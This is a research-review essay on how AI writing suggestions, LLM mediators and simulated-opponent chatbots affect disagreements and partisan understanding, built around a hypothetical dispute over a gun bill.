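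People who send a suggestion unchanged may still have considered what it said. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, participants rejected some because they disagreed with them or wanted to keep their own voice. But one said that suggestions were "more like a default", and another took fluent wording as a sign that the writer knew the subject and "kinda started believing in it". This is a particular concern if the suggestions are slanted, since they can then shift writers' own opinions.

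In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people who had AI help answering vaccine-sceptical posts thought their replies were more effective but less authentic. Only those who used the AI without guidance felt that their replies reflected their genuine thoughts significantly less than replies written alone. A tool that guides people through their own reasoning may therefore do less harm than one that offers finished text.

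The sender's approval doesn't guarantee that readers get the right impression either. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted paragraphs gave readers a distorted picture of the writers and their opinions, even though the writers had edited and approved the text. The study's 11,091 readers judged writers either by these paragraphs or by ones the same writers had written alone. Ruth could therefore agree with every word of a suggested reply and still give Carl a less accurate idea of what she thinks by sending it.

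### How recipients judge messages they suspect

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied 219 pairs who discussed a policy issue by text. The researchers randomly chose who could use Google's "smart replies", which are short ready-made answers. Recipients couldn't see which messages were smart replies. The more smart replies people sent, the more cooperative their partners thought they were and the closer their partners felt to them.

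By contrast, the more people believed that their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they rated that partner. They weren't good at telling who used them. The correlation between belief and actual use was only 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. Suspicion may not have caused the harsher ratings, since people may have been quicker to suspect a partner who already seemed cold.

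Suspicion was also common in the social media experiment with 680 people, where Møller and colleagues asked participants which of the others they thought had used AI. Participants suspected about 14% of the others in groups without AI tools, and between 38% and 44% in groups with them. Many described other people's AI text as robotic or generic. With three of the four tools, people gave lower ratings to the replies they received. Suggested replies were the exception, with ratings slightly above those in groups without AI. That tool offered agreeing, neutral and disagreeing replies, and in the political discussion people chose the agreeing reply about half the time. Recipients may have liked being agreed with, but agreeing with Carl wouldn't help Ruth tell him honestly that she supports the bill.

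People are much less suspicious when nothing prompts them to think about AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a job as a nanny. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, but the researchers told readers different things about them. Readers then rated Alex on ten qualities, including sincerity and thoughtfulness. In the table, zero is about the average rating, and higher is better.

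| What readers learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Readers thought better of Alex when they believed Alex wrote the email than when they knew a chatbot did, and the difference was very large (*d* = 1.69). A random reader from the first group would think better of Alex than a random reader from the second about 88% of the time. Readers who were told nothing about who wrote the email judged Alex as if no AI were involved, even though 46% of the participants had used a chatbot for a message of their own in the previous two weeks.

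Readers who knew that either a person or an AI could have written it were only a little harsher. Zhu and Molnar assume that these readers weighted their impressions of the two by how likely they thought each was. The drop from 0.39 to 0.13 is about a fifth of the whole drop to −0.94, so they seem to have put the chance of AI authorship at about one in five.

Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that the pair later extended the work to more than 1,300 people, with messages that included an apology, and again found a penalty when people knew AI had written the message. In *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Molnar told PsyPost that the penalty seems to apply only when people know or strongly suspect that the sender used AI.

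### Whether disclosure removes the benefit

Ruth could avoid the penalty by keeping quiet about the model, but then Carl's good opinion of her would depend on a false belief about who wrote the message. Telling him would probably hurt his opinion of her less if the model had only helped with wording than if it had composed the message. The harshest judgment in Zhu and Molnar's paper was of a sender who hadn't changed a word of the AI's text. They also cite an experiment in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less forgiving, when the sender had used AI. The effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar.

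Two experiments on emotional support come closer to testing whether people feel understood. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes one in which AI replies did better than human ones unless people believed that an AI had answered them. When the researchers labelled both kinds accurately, people felt equally heard by either. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes another, in which every reply came from an AI. People found the replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human-written, but less so the more they believed that AI had edited them. This evidence suggests that disclosure could cancel the advantage of AI wording without making it worse than a person's own.

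AI labels seem to matter less when a message is meant to make an argument. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers' opinions by nearly 10 points out of 100, and an AI label made no significant difference. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought it came from an AI. But those readers weren't trying to work out whether a particular person had listened to them. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and relationships, concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the idea that the sender has outsourced personal effort. Carl could accept a good argument written by an AI, but he would learn little about Ruth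 from an AI-written "I see why that worries you."

None of these experiments labelled relational suggestions as AI-written during a live disagreement. In Huq and colleagues' assisted sessions, everyone saw suggestions on their own screen and could guess that the others did too, yet people still mixed more with relational help. So knowing that AI may be involved doesn't seem to cancel the effect. Labelling each message GPT-4o had written would be a harder test, because people would know exactly which friendly remarks the sender had selected rather than written.

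## A mediator that joins the dispute

The assistants described so far worked for one person, and the recipient could not see which words came from a model. A mediator speaks to both people in its own name, so Carl would not have to wonder who had written its messages. It can also ask either person a question, or propose a solution neither has thought of.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested a mediator built on OpenAI's GPT-5 in live disputes about a basketball jersey. The mediator suggested far more deals than untrained human mediators did, and sellers' messages became less negative after it intervened. It did not clearly increase the number of agreements, and the researchers did not measure whether the two sides understood each other better.

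### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

The scenario comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of thousands of role-played disputes with participants from more than 75 countries. A buyer has ordered a jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing and has refused a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle whether the buyer gets a refund, whether each review stays up, and who apologises.

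In the 2026 experiment, 164 Americans recruited online played the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator. Earlier disputes had typically broken down when the seller responded angrily to an angry buyer, but many human buyers never got angry. Sellers learned only afterwards that the buyer was a machine. The AI mediator joined 55 of the disputes, a human mediator without professional training joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

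The AI mediator worked in two steps:

1. After every message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini, a smaller and faster model, read the conversation and rated from 1 to 10 whether the mediator should step in. Its instructions listed personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstandings, unreasonable demands and requests for help as reasons to do so.
2. If the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. Its instructions were to stay neutral and guide the two towards a voluntary agreement. Otherwise the conversation carried on.

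Human mediators had the same list of reasons. They stepped in an average of 6.2 times per dispute, compared with 7.1 times for the AI mediator. After eight messages, the buyer or seller could propose a final deal or walk away. The seller received basic pay of $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3, but lost the bonus if either side walked away.

### What a deal was worth

Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues to show how much each mattered. The buyer's points were always the same. Both kinds of mediator could see both sets of points.

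| Issue | Buyer wants | Buyer's points | Seller wants | Average seller's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | a full refund | 57 | no refund | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | to keep it | 14 | to have it removed | 30.3 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | to have it removed | 16 | to keep it | 15.7 |
| Apology | to receive one | 13 | to receive one | 15.1 |

A person's score for a deal is the sum, over the four issues, of

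points for the issue × how fully the person got what they wanted

The second number was 1 for a complete success, 0.5 for a partial refund and 0 for a failure. If anyone walked away, both sides scored zero.

If both reviews are removed and both sides apologise, a full refund gives the buyer 57 + 16 + 13 = 86 points and the average seller 30.3 + 15.1 = 45.4. The table shows how the totals change with the refund.

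| Refund | Buyer | Average seller | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| Partial | 57.5 | 64.9 | 122.4 |
| None | 29 | 84.3 | 113.3 |

The full refund produces the highest total because it adds 57 points to the buyer's score and takes only 38.9 from the seller's. But it leaves the seller with little more than half the points they would get without a refund. A mediator that aims for the most joint points would therefore press the average seller to give a full refund, however neutral its tone. Adding the scores together also assumes that a point means the same to both people, but someone who hardly cares about the dispute has the same 100 points to allocate as someone who is furious about it.

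Removing the buyer's review is a better example of a trade, since it gives the seller 30.3 points and takes 14 from the buyer. Hale and Gratch measured how much room a dispute has for such trades by its integrative potential, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. It is 0 when both people spread their points in the same proportions, and 1 when they care about entirely different issues. It is only about 0.08 for the average seller, because the refund matters most to both sides. It would be about 0.54 for a hypothetical seller who puts 60 points on removing the bad review, 10 on the refund and 15 on each of the other issues. The deal with a full refund would give that seller 75 points and the two sides 161 in total. A mediator who spots trades well should help most in disputes like that one.

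### What the AI mediator changed

| Outcome | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended in a walk-away | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Seller's negative emotion, before and after a mediator's message | 0.24, then 0.18 | no significant fall | no significant fall |
| Opportunities in which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The walk-away rates could easily differ this much by chance (*p* = .53). With so few disputes, the data are consistent with anything from about 25 percentage points fewer walk-aways with the AI mediator than with no mediator to 11 points more.

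To measure emotion, the researchers had GPT-4.1 divide each message into shares of anger, joy, fear and so on, with a neutral share if needed, adding up to 1. They defined negative emotion as the sum of anger, fear and sadness, and compared its level in what the seller wrote just before and just after each message from the mediator. They made the same comparison in disputes without a mediator, at the points where GPT-5 mini would have stepped in, which helps account for the fact that people often calm down a little anyway after being at their angriest. Negative emotion fell by about 0.3 of a standard deviation after the AI's messages.

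The emotion labels are a weak point. When people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their ratings correlated with GPT-4.1's at 0.58 for anger, but only 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. Two of the three components of "negative emotion" therefore bore almost no relation to what human readers saw. Fear and anger contributed most to the difference between conditions, and the difference in anger alone fell just short of significance (*p* = .07). Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but not by significantly more than in the other conditions.

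The evidence on trade-offs is stronger, though a model labelled those messages too. The AI mediator made concrete proposals, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, with both sides updating their reviews. One human mediator wrote only that the buyer and seller "will have to make some compromises". Where there was more room for trades, sellers with the AI mediator scored better relative to those with a human one (*p* = .04). The result for joint points was borderline (*p* = .056). Walk-aways counted as zero, so higher scores could reflect better deals, more frequent deals, or both.

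The experiment's most serious limit is that GPT-4o played one of the disputants. When two people play out the same scenario, about one dispute in five ends with someone walking away. In this experiment, more than half of the disputes without a mediator ended that way, so GPT-4o seems to have been a much harder opponent than a typical person. It may also have responded differently from a person to another model's proposals. And since the human mediators were amateurs, the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 would do better than a professional.

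### Settling a dispute and understanding the other side

The points record what the buyer and seller agreed to do. A seller could take the jersey back, delete the review and still believe that the buyer was a cheat. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, found a pattern of "surface-level consensus" in legal mediations where models played the people involved.

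Ruth and Carl have little to trade. Neither can amend the bill, and neither owes the other money. They could agree to delete their insults and stop posting, which would end the quarrel, but Carl would still think that Ruth wanted his rifles. A joint statement might be a better settlement, but somebody would first have to find out what each thinks.

Mediators disagree about how far to push people towards a solution. In facilitative mediation, the mediator structures a process that helps the parties reach their own agreement. *Styles of Mediation* describes this as the only type taught and practised in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the Daily Journal, a facilitative mediator asks questions, validates points of view and looks for the interests underneath, but makes no recommendation. Bush and Folger (2005) explain in *The Promise of Mediation* that evaluative mediators steer people towards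 outcomes that largely match their legal rights. Critics of this style worry that the mediator's evaluation may be wrong, according to IMI, which also reports that most training still teaches the facilitative approach.

Hale and Gratch use "evaluative" more broadly, for any mediator who suggests solutions, and think language models may naturally tend to do this. But the set-up could also explain the tendency, because GPT-5 had a dispute with many things to trade and a list of exactly how much each side valued them.

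An earlier test suggests the opposite. For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes about matters such as missing parcels and noisy dogs. They used the design of *LLMediator* (2023), a chat platform on which GPT-4 can draft messages for a human mediator. For each dispute, GPT-4o and some of the researchers chose from 13 kinds of intervention and wrote a message. GPT-4o most often chose to help the parties understand each other's views. Evaluators who didn't know who had written each message rated GPT-4o's as equal to or better than the human one in 84% of the disputes, partly because the humans often proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault. However, none of the human writers or evaluators had experience in mediation, and because the disputes were invented, no disputants replied to the messages.

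A mediator would have to ask Ruth and Carl about their priorities, because it would not start with a list of them. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied how well a model does this in private, before the two sides meet. Thirty-eight students imagined a conflict with two roommates over chores, noise and guests, and spent 8 to 10 minutes preparing with either a GPT-4o system or a professional mediator. The system's guesses about what the students wanted had 36% less error than the professionals'. But neither kind of preparation significantly changed how ready students felt to understand the other side.

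The AI may also have hardened the students' positions. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19% of the professionals'. On a 5-point scale, students' ratings of how much the three issues mattered rose by an average of 0.20 after they talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 after they talked to a professional. Revised instructions, which told the model to challenge vague answers and ask how a roommate might see things, cut the affirming messages to 17% in a second group of 22 students. Bergen and Kraus don't report whether positions still hardened. The samples are small, so the pattern is only a warning, but an AI mediator could likewise learn exactly what Ruth cares about and, by agreeing with her along the way, make her less willing to listen to Carl.

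### When to step in

A mediator that speaks too early interrupts people who might have sorted things out themselves. If it waits too long, they may have stopped listening.

The 1-to-10 trigger in the jersey experiment grew out of work that the same group began in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and extended in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 read 1,782 jersey disputes between two people and rated after each exchange how much they needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes where someone walked away and 3.16 in those that ended in agreement. They were also higher when people reported more frustration. So GPT-4 could recognise a dispute in trouble, although the averages include late exchanges, when the trouble may have been obvious to anyone. Recognising trouble is also easier than knowing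 whether a mediator's message would help.

The researchers then asked 106 people to compare one of GPT-4's interventions with an amateur mediator's, without saying which was which. Seventy-one preferred GPT-4's and 35 preferred the amateur's. The raters were bystanders, though, and an intervention that looks sensible to them may still annoy the people arguing.

In a further 98 disputes, two people argued while a third person mediated live. The two sides reached agreement in 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4o later read the same disputes and marked where it would have stepped in. Walk-aways ended 29% of disputes for the half of mediators whose timing was least like GPT-4o's, compared with 11% for the other half.

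Easy disputes would produce this pattern whether or not GPT-4o's timing was good. If two people are getting along, neither the mediator nor the model has reason to step in, so their timing matches perfectly and the dispute ends well. In long, bitter disputes, the mediator and the model have many more chances to differ.

Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, compared the timing of eight models across many more kinds of conflict, with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 playing all the disputants. They based 40 disputes on real ones and kept only those that ended without agreement in three attempts without a mediator. Unlike in the jersey experiment, the mediators could not see what each side wanted most. The main score was the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removed:

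(agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

On a scale from 0 to 1, if two sides reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the score is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 33%. The best model, GPT-5.4 mini, averaged 34.4%.

The two models that responded fastest when agreement fell, Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B, had the lowest scores, at 19.9% and 15.7%. Early messages helped most when people were emotionally reactive, while later ones helped most when there was a third disputant or a long history, perhaps because the mediator had more to summarise. Every mediator did worse when both sides were reactive, the case most like Ruth and Carl's. Disputes between buyers and sellers were the easiest, with an average score of 41.3% against 16.6% for disputes inside organisations, so the jersey scenario may make AI mediators look better than they would in other disputes.

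Research with real disputants gives another reason for a mediator to speak early. RSI's *How Well Can an AI Facilitator Recognize Emotions During Dispute Resolution?* summarises a study in which GPT-4o labelled emotions in disputes. Anger led to more anger, but compassion also led to more compassion when it came early. A mediator that speaks only after a high rating may miss the chance to encourage compassion early.

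A model may also step in early without regard to what is being said. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, had GPT-4o mini write 1,661 conversations between characters from different countries, with a conflict inserted at a chosen turn. Six models then read 158 of these conversations and picked the turn at which a mediator should step in. The correct turn was always between the third and the eighth, so guessing among those six would be right 16.7% of the time. The models were right between 11.3% and 35.8% of the time, and five of the six did worse when they reasoned step by step. Most of their wrong answers were too early. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the third turn in 82% of conversations.

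All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the fault may be easy to fix. After training on other conversations from the collection, three of them picked the right turn 92% to 98% of the time. When the training left out every conversation involving China, Canada or Japan, they picked the right turn in 39% to 84% of those conversations. But the "right" turn is the one where the researchers' program inserted the conflict. A message just before an insult might do more good than one just after it, and the benchmark would count the earlier message as a mistake.

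### What to write to people in a flame war

*From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) used real quarrels much like Ruth and Carl's. They came from 737 Reddit threads about games, lifestyle, religion, social justice, sport and technology, in which Gemini 2.5 had detected flame wars. Each of 12 models had two tasks. In the judgment task, the model assessed how fair the arguments were and identified what had set people off. In the steering task, it wrote a message to calm the exchange and return it to the actual disagreement.

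For each thread, three large models proposed principles that a good mediator should follow, and people edited the list. A small model then scored the 12 models' answers against that list from 1 to 10. The averages fell in a narrow range, from 7.81 for Llama 3.2 3B to 8.41 for two versions of Claude 4.5. These scores show only that one model rated the others' writing as suitable.

To estimate the effect on the people arguing, Li and colleagues had a small model write their next replies. The toxicity scores of these replies ranged from 25.4 to 39.9 depending on the mediator, while argumentativeness stayed between 6.0 and 6.4. The researchers conclude that mediation reduced toxicity, but their results table gives no score for the same threads without a mediator, so readers can't check by how much. No Reddit user saw any of the messages. Language models may also argue differently from people,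 and *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) notes that few studies have tested whether they behave like people in heated, emotional exchanges.

The researchers also compared the models' messages with ones that human mediators had written for an earlier collection. The models' messages were longer and much harder to read (*d* of about 2.0). The humans asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often. Some of these differences may arise because the two collections contained different threads. Asking too few questions would be a handicap with Carl, who never mentions his objection to the records in his posts. Models don't always ask fewer questions than people, though. In the jersey disputes, GPT-5 asked for clarification more often than the amateurs did.

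In one of Lee and colleagues' invented conversations, Kelly, an American student, wants to give a friend champagne, while Omar, from Mongolia, wants to give a cashmere scarf. Omar eventually says that it's all the same and they should "live and let live". Without a mediator, he goes on to insist on the scarf. In the other version, the mediator asks both of them what their gift means to them, without proposing a deal or taking a side. Omar still wants the scarf, but explains that in his culture such a gift honours a person's achievement. A mediator could similarly ask Carl what worries him most about the bill.

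Lee and colleagues scored mediators by how far speakers advanced on a six-stage scale of attitudes to cultural difference. The scale runs from not noticing the difference, through treating it as a threat, to accepting another view as equally valid and being able to adopt it. A model judged the speaker's stage at each turn. After the six mediator models' messages, speakers had advanced by an average of 0.7 to 1.4 stages, depending on the model. When the models had guidance on what to do at each stage, the range was 0.7 to 1.5.

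The researchers then checked these scores against people's judgments of 30 conversations, half with high scores and half with low ones. Six raters first said whether, in the speaker's place, they would come to see the other person's perspective as legitimate and equally valid. Their ratings averaged 3.38 out of 5 for high-scoring conversations and 2.36 for low-scoring ones. The averages were closer, at 3.62 and 3.31, when raters judged whether the mediator had helped the two speakers understand each other's positions. A mediator that is better at making people more accepting may therefore be only slightly better at helping them understand each other. Because a model had written both speakers, nobody could ask either of them whether the other had understood their view correctly.

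## A chatbot that explains the other side's view

A mediator needs both people to take part. Ruth could instead ask a chatbot on her own to answer as a gun owner who opposes the background-check bill. She could ask blunt questions without offending anyone, and Carl wouldn't need to know. But this would help her understand her opponents only if the chatbot described their views as they would, and if hearing those views corrected her mistakes about them.

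*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports five preregistered studies with 3,960 American partisans. Most of the participants talked to chatbots, many of which played supporters of the other party. These chatbots exaggerated the supporters' views, but participants' beliefs about the other party still became more accurate, mainly because Democrats' initial beliefs were even more exaggerated than the chatbots' portrayals.

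### Scoring a belief about the other party

Only one of the five studies measured accuracy. In it, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated six statements about their own environmental values and habits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am concerned about wasting the resources of our planet." They also guessed how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. Each person's score was

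belief accuracy = −|the person's guess − the other party's real average|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the error counts, not its direction. A perfect guess scores 0, and a Democrat who guessed 2 when the Republican average was 3.7 would score −1.7.

Participants then chatted with GPT-4o for ten minutes. Their task was to learn how the other party thinks about environmental policy, and GPT-4o had instructions to answer as an American consumer who identified with that party. Afterwards they guessed again. They also rated their warmth towards the other party before and after the chat.

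| | Democrats judging Republicans | Republicans judging Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Other party's real average | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| Average guess beforehand | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| Chatbot's own answers | 3.08 | 4.58 |
| Average error before the conversation | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| Average error after it | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Warmth before the conversation | 22.6 | 35.9 |
| Warmth after it | 27.8 | 39.5 |

Some people guessed too high and others too low, so the average error is larger than the gap between the average guess and the truth. Across both parties, the average error fell by 0.39 points (*d* = 0.46) and warmth rose by 4.3 degrees (*d* = 0.37). About half of the participants felt warmer afterwards, and most of the rest didn't change.

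This study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from participants answering the same questions twice or working out what the researchers hoped to see. The researchers advise more caution about the gains in accuracy than about the gains in warmth, which they also tested against control groups.

### A more extreme version of each party

The researchers gave the chatbots the same six statements to measure their positions. The real parties' averages were 0.42 points apart, while the chatbots' were 1.49 points apart, so by this measure the chatbots exaggerated the gap by a factor of about three and a half. But the Republican chatbot was still much closer to real Republicans than the average Democrat's guess was, so Democrats who moved their guesses towards the chatbot's position usually made them more accurate.

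Republicans had less to gain. Their average guess about Democrats was only 0.19 points off, and the chatbot was 0.43 points off in the other direction. Individual Republicans made larger errors than that, so many could still learn something. But a Republican who already had a good idea of what Democrats think could have come away with a worse one. The same could happen to Ruth if she already knows several hunters well.

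The questionnaire may also make the chatbots look more extreme than they sounded in conversation. Another model classified only 1.5% of the chatbots' messages in this study as reinforcing a stereotype of the party. In one of the later studies, a Republican chatbot wrote in favour of protecting the environment while balancing that with jobs and growth.

A chatbot can get a party's average opinion right and still miss how much its members differ. Republicans' answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.06. If the scores followed bell curves, the Republican would hold the greener view in more than a third of random pairs of one Republican and one Democrat. The researchers compared only averages, so their results don't show how much of this variety the chatbots lost. A model that summarises many people's opinions could likewise describe the average correctly but leave out a minority.

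Models' errors can also differ between social groups. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared model-generated social networks with people's own reports of their contact with Democrats and Republicans. Every model underestimated how much contact Hispanic people have with Democrats. The models also consistently underestimated contact with Republicans among Protestants, Midwesterners and people aged 75 or older. These findings concern whom people know rather than what they believe, but they are a reason to check a chatbot's portrayal of each group's views separately.

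A simulated opponent may become less typical of the people it represents when someone argues with it. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), small models playing political characters adhered more closely to their characters' ideology and produced more extreme content when responding to counter-arguments. A model scored the responses, and larger models may behave differently. Still, Ruth would probably learn more by questioning her simulated gun owner than by trying to win an argument with him.

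### What made people warmer

Participants who ended the ten-minute conversation with more accurate beliefs also tended to end it feeling warmer toward the other side, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting points. That fits the idea that correcting a misperception reduces dislike. But the link appeared only among Democrats, with a correlation of 0.22 between the gain in accuracy and the gain in warmth. Among Republicans the correlation was −0.01, yet they still warmed by about 3.5 degrees. Something else must have warmed them, and it may have helped warm Democrats too. The researchers didn't control who learned most, so open-minded Democrats may have been more willing both to learn and to feel warmer.

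A second study tested whether any pleasant activity would have the same effect. The researchers randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a chatbot playing a Republican, debate cats and dogs with another chatbot, or play the video game Space Invaders. Afterwards, those who had talked to the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees, compared with 17.0 for those who had debated pets and 17.1 for those who had played the game. So chatting with a bot wasn't enough to produce the effect. A model also rated the Republican chatbot as slightly less empathetic than the one that debated pets, which supports the researchers' view that information mattered more than friendliness.

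That view is harder to defend for the two later experiments, because the researchers gave the chatbots new instructions to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, admit where their own side gets things wrong, bring up shared values, and be warm and self-deprecating. Few people in a political argument do all of that. The later results therefore show how people respond to an unusually agreeable opponent, who may be much more pleasant to talk to than a typical one.

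### Whether it changed what people did, and for how long

In a later experiment on behaviour, 1,069 people spent five minutes with either an other-party chatbot on immigration or the chatbot that debated pets. They then chose to spend three minutes either talking to a real supporter of the other party or writing about their own death, and had to do what they chose. Of those who had talked to the other-party chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the rest (*p* = .025). The effect was clear among Republicans but not among Democrats, although the difference between the parties could be due to chance.

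Another study used the same unpleasant writing task to measure how much people disliked the idea of talking to the other side. The researchers varied the task's length until each participant found it about as bad as three minutes of conversation. The average was 9.65 minutes for a human partner and 5.06 for a chatbot, but the medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. Most people therefore made little distinction between the two, and the large difference in averages came from a minority who badly wanted to avoid a human opponent. Chatbots might be most useful to that minority, though their fears may have been exaggerated, since people disagreed politely in the real conversations that followed and nobody insulted their partner.

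The warmth faded quickly. In the final experiment, five minutes with a Republican chatbot made Democrats 9.75 degrees warmer towards Republicans than a debate about pets did. A week later the difference was 1.0 degree, which could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, which compared ranks instead of raw ratings, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. What remained seemed largest among the most extreme partisans, but the planned test of that pattern wasn't significant. The researchers measured accuracy only right after a conversation, so nobody knows whether the corrected beliefs lasted longer than the warmth.

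### Asking the people a restatement describes

A chatbot that matches a party's average on a questionnaire may still restate that party's views unfairly. It could choose the right number from 1 to 5 and then give reasons that no gun owner would recognise as their own. A stricter check is to ask gun owners to judge the reasons without telling them who wrote them.

This is the idea behind the Ideological Turing Test, which people pass if they can pretend to be on the other side without its real members noticing. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* credits the name to the economist Bryan Caplan. It plays on Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person.

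Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a version with 600 human writers who disagreed about veganism, Covid vaccines or Brexit. Each wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Other participants rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons. A writer passed if people who held the opposing position agreed with the imitated reasons at least as much as with reasons written by their own side. The researchers found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics. Writers who passed were less likely to consider their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

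*Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which American partisans wrote 100-word statements explaining why they were Democrats or Republicans, whether or not they actually belonged to that party. Both sides could imitate the other convincingly.

These studies test different knowledge from the surveys in which partisans badly misjudge each other, so the results need not conflict. Ruth could write a persuasive paragraph about government overreach and still believe that far more gun owners support violence than really do. She would know their arguments without knowing how common each view is. The same could be true of a chatbot, so it needs both tests.

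All the writers in these experiments were people. To test a model in the same way, researchers could mix its statement of the case against the bill with statements by real opponents, then ask other opponents how much they agree with each one and whether anything is missing or slanted. Asking readers to identify the model's statement would be less informative, because they could recognize its writing style even if its account was fair. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people distinguished models' justifications for choices from human ones more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time.

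Convincing the general public isn't enough either. *Voters find AI generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people rated AI-written answers to questions from the BBC programme *Question Time* as more authentic and relevant than real politicians' answers. The raters were 948 British citizens, according to The Decoder. A politician might still have objected that the AI's answer was not what they believed.

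The check can be much simpler for a single person. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked people to write at least 100 characters about a political issue they cared about. GPT-4.1 summarised what they wrote, and they could correct the summary before the experiment continued, though some may have let a poor summary pass because they were in a hurry. A mediator could let Carl correct a summary of his view before showing it to Ruth.

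### Chatbots that defy expectations

Kim and colleagues needed the summaries for an experiment on what happens when a party supporter holds an unexpected opinion. They randomly assigned each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to one of four chatbots. The chatbot spoke as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's view. The comparison group talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

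The main outcome was affective polarization, measured as the gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and the other party. At the start, they rated their own party at 74.1 degrees and the other party at 26.6, a gap of about 47.5. An other-party chatbot that agreed with the participant reduced the gap by 5.3 degrees relative to the comparison group, mostly because people felt 4.3 degrees warmer towards the other party.

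An own-party chatbot that disagreed also reduced the gap, by 3.1 degrees, but 2.3 of those degrees came from participants feeling colder towards their own party. If Ruth's rating of Democrats fell from 74 to 64 and her rating of Republicans stayed at 27, her affective polarization would drop by 10 degrees, even though she thought no better of Carl and had learned nothing new about him.

The other-party chatbot that disagreed reduced the gap by 3.0 degrees. But the effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position, so this is weak evidence that hearing an ordinary opponent helps.

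The experiment also changed where people thought the parties stood. After talking with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, participants placed that party's position 11.3 points closer to their own on a 100-point scale. After talking with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, they placed their party 5.4 points further away. Neither change is evidence of better understanding, because the researchers had chosen the chatbots' opinions to agree or disagree with each participant, whatever most supporters of the party believed. If most Republicans oppose Ruth's bill, a Republican chatbot that supports it could make her feel warmer toward Republicans but give her a less accurate picture of their views. Participants rated the chatbots with unexpected opinions as less accurate representatives of their parties.

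The conversations didn't change people's own positions on the issue. In a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, only one of the main effects was still statistically clear. People who had met a member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw that party as 3.9 points further from their own view.

People might not choose these conversations either. On a 5-point scale, they were 0.8 points less satisfied with an own-party chatbot that disagreed, and 0.3 points less satisfied with an other-party chatbot that agreed, than with an own-party chatbot that agreed. A company would have little commercial reason to make a chatbot surprise people who use it for political reassurance.

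Making people's opinions more moderate doesn't reliably make them fairer to opponents. Argyle et al. (2025) found that persuasive AI messages moderated some people's attitudes, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on democratic reciprocity.

### An opponent that listens

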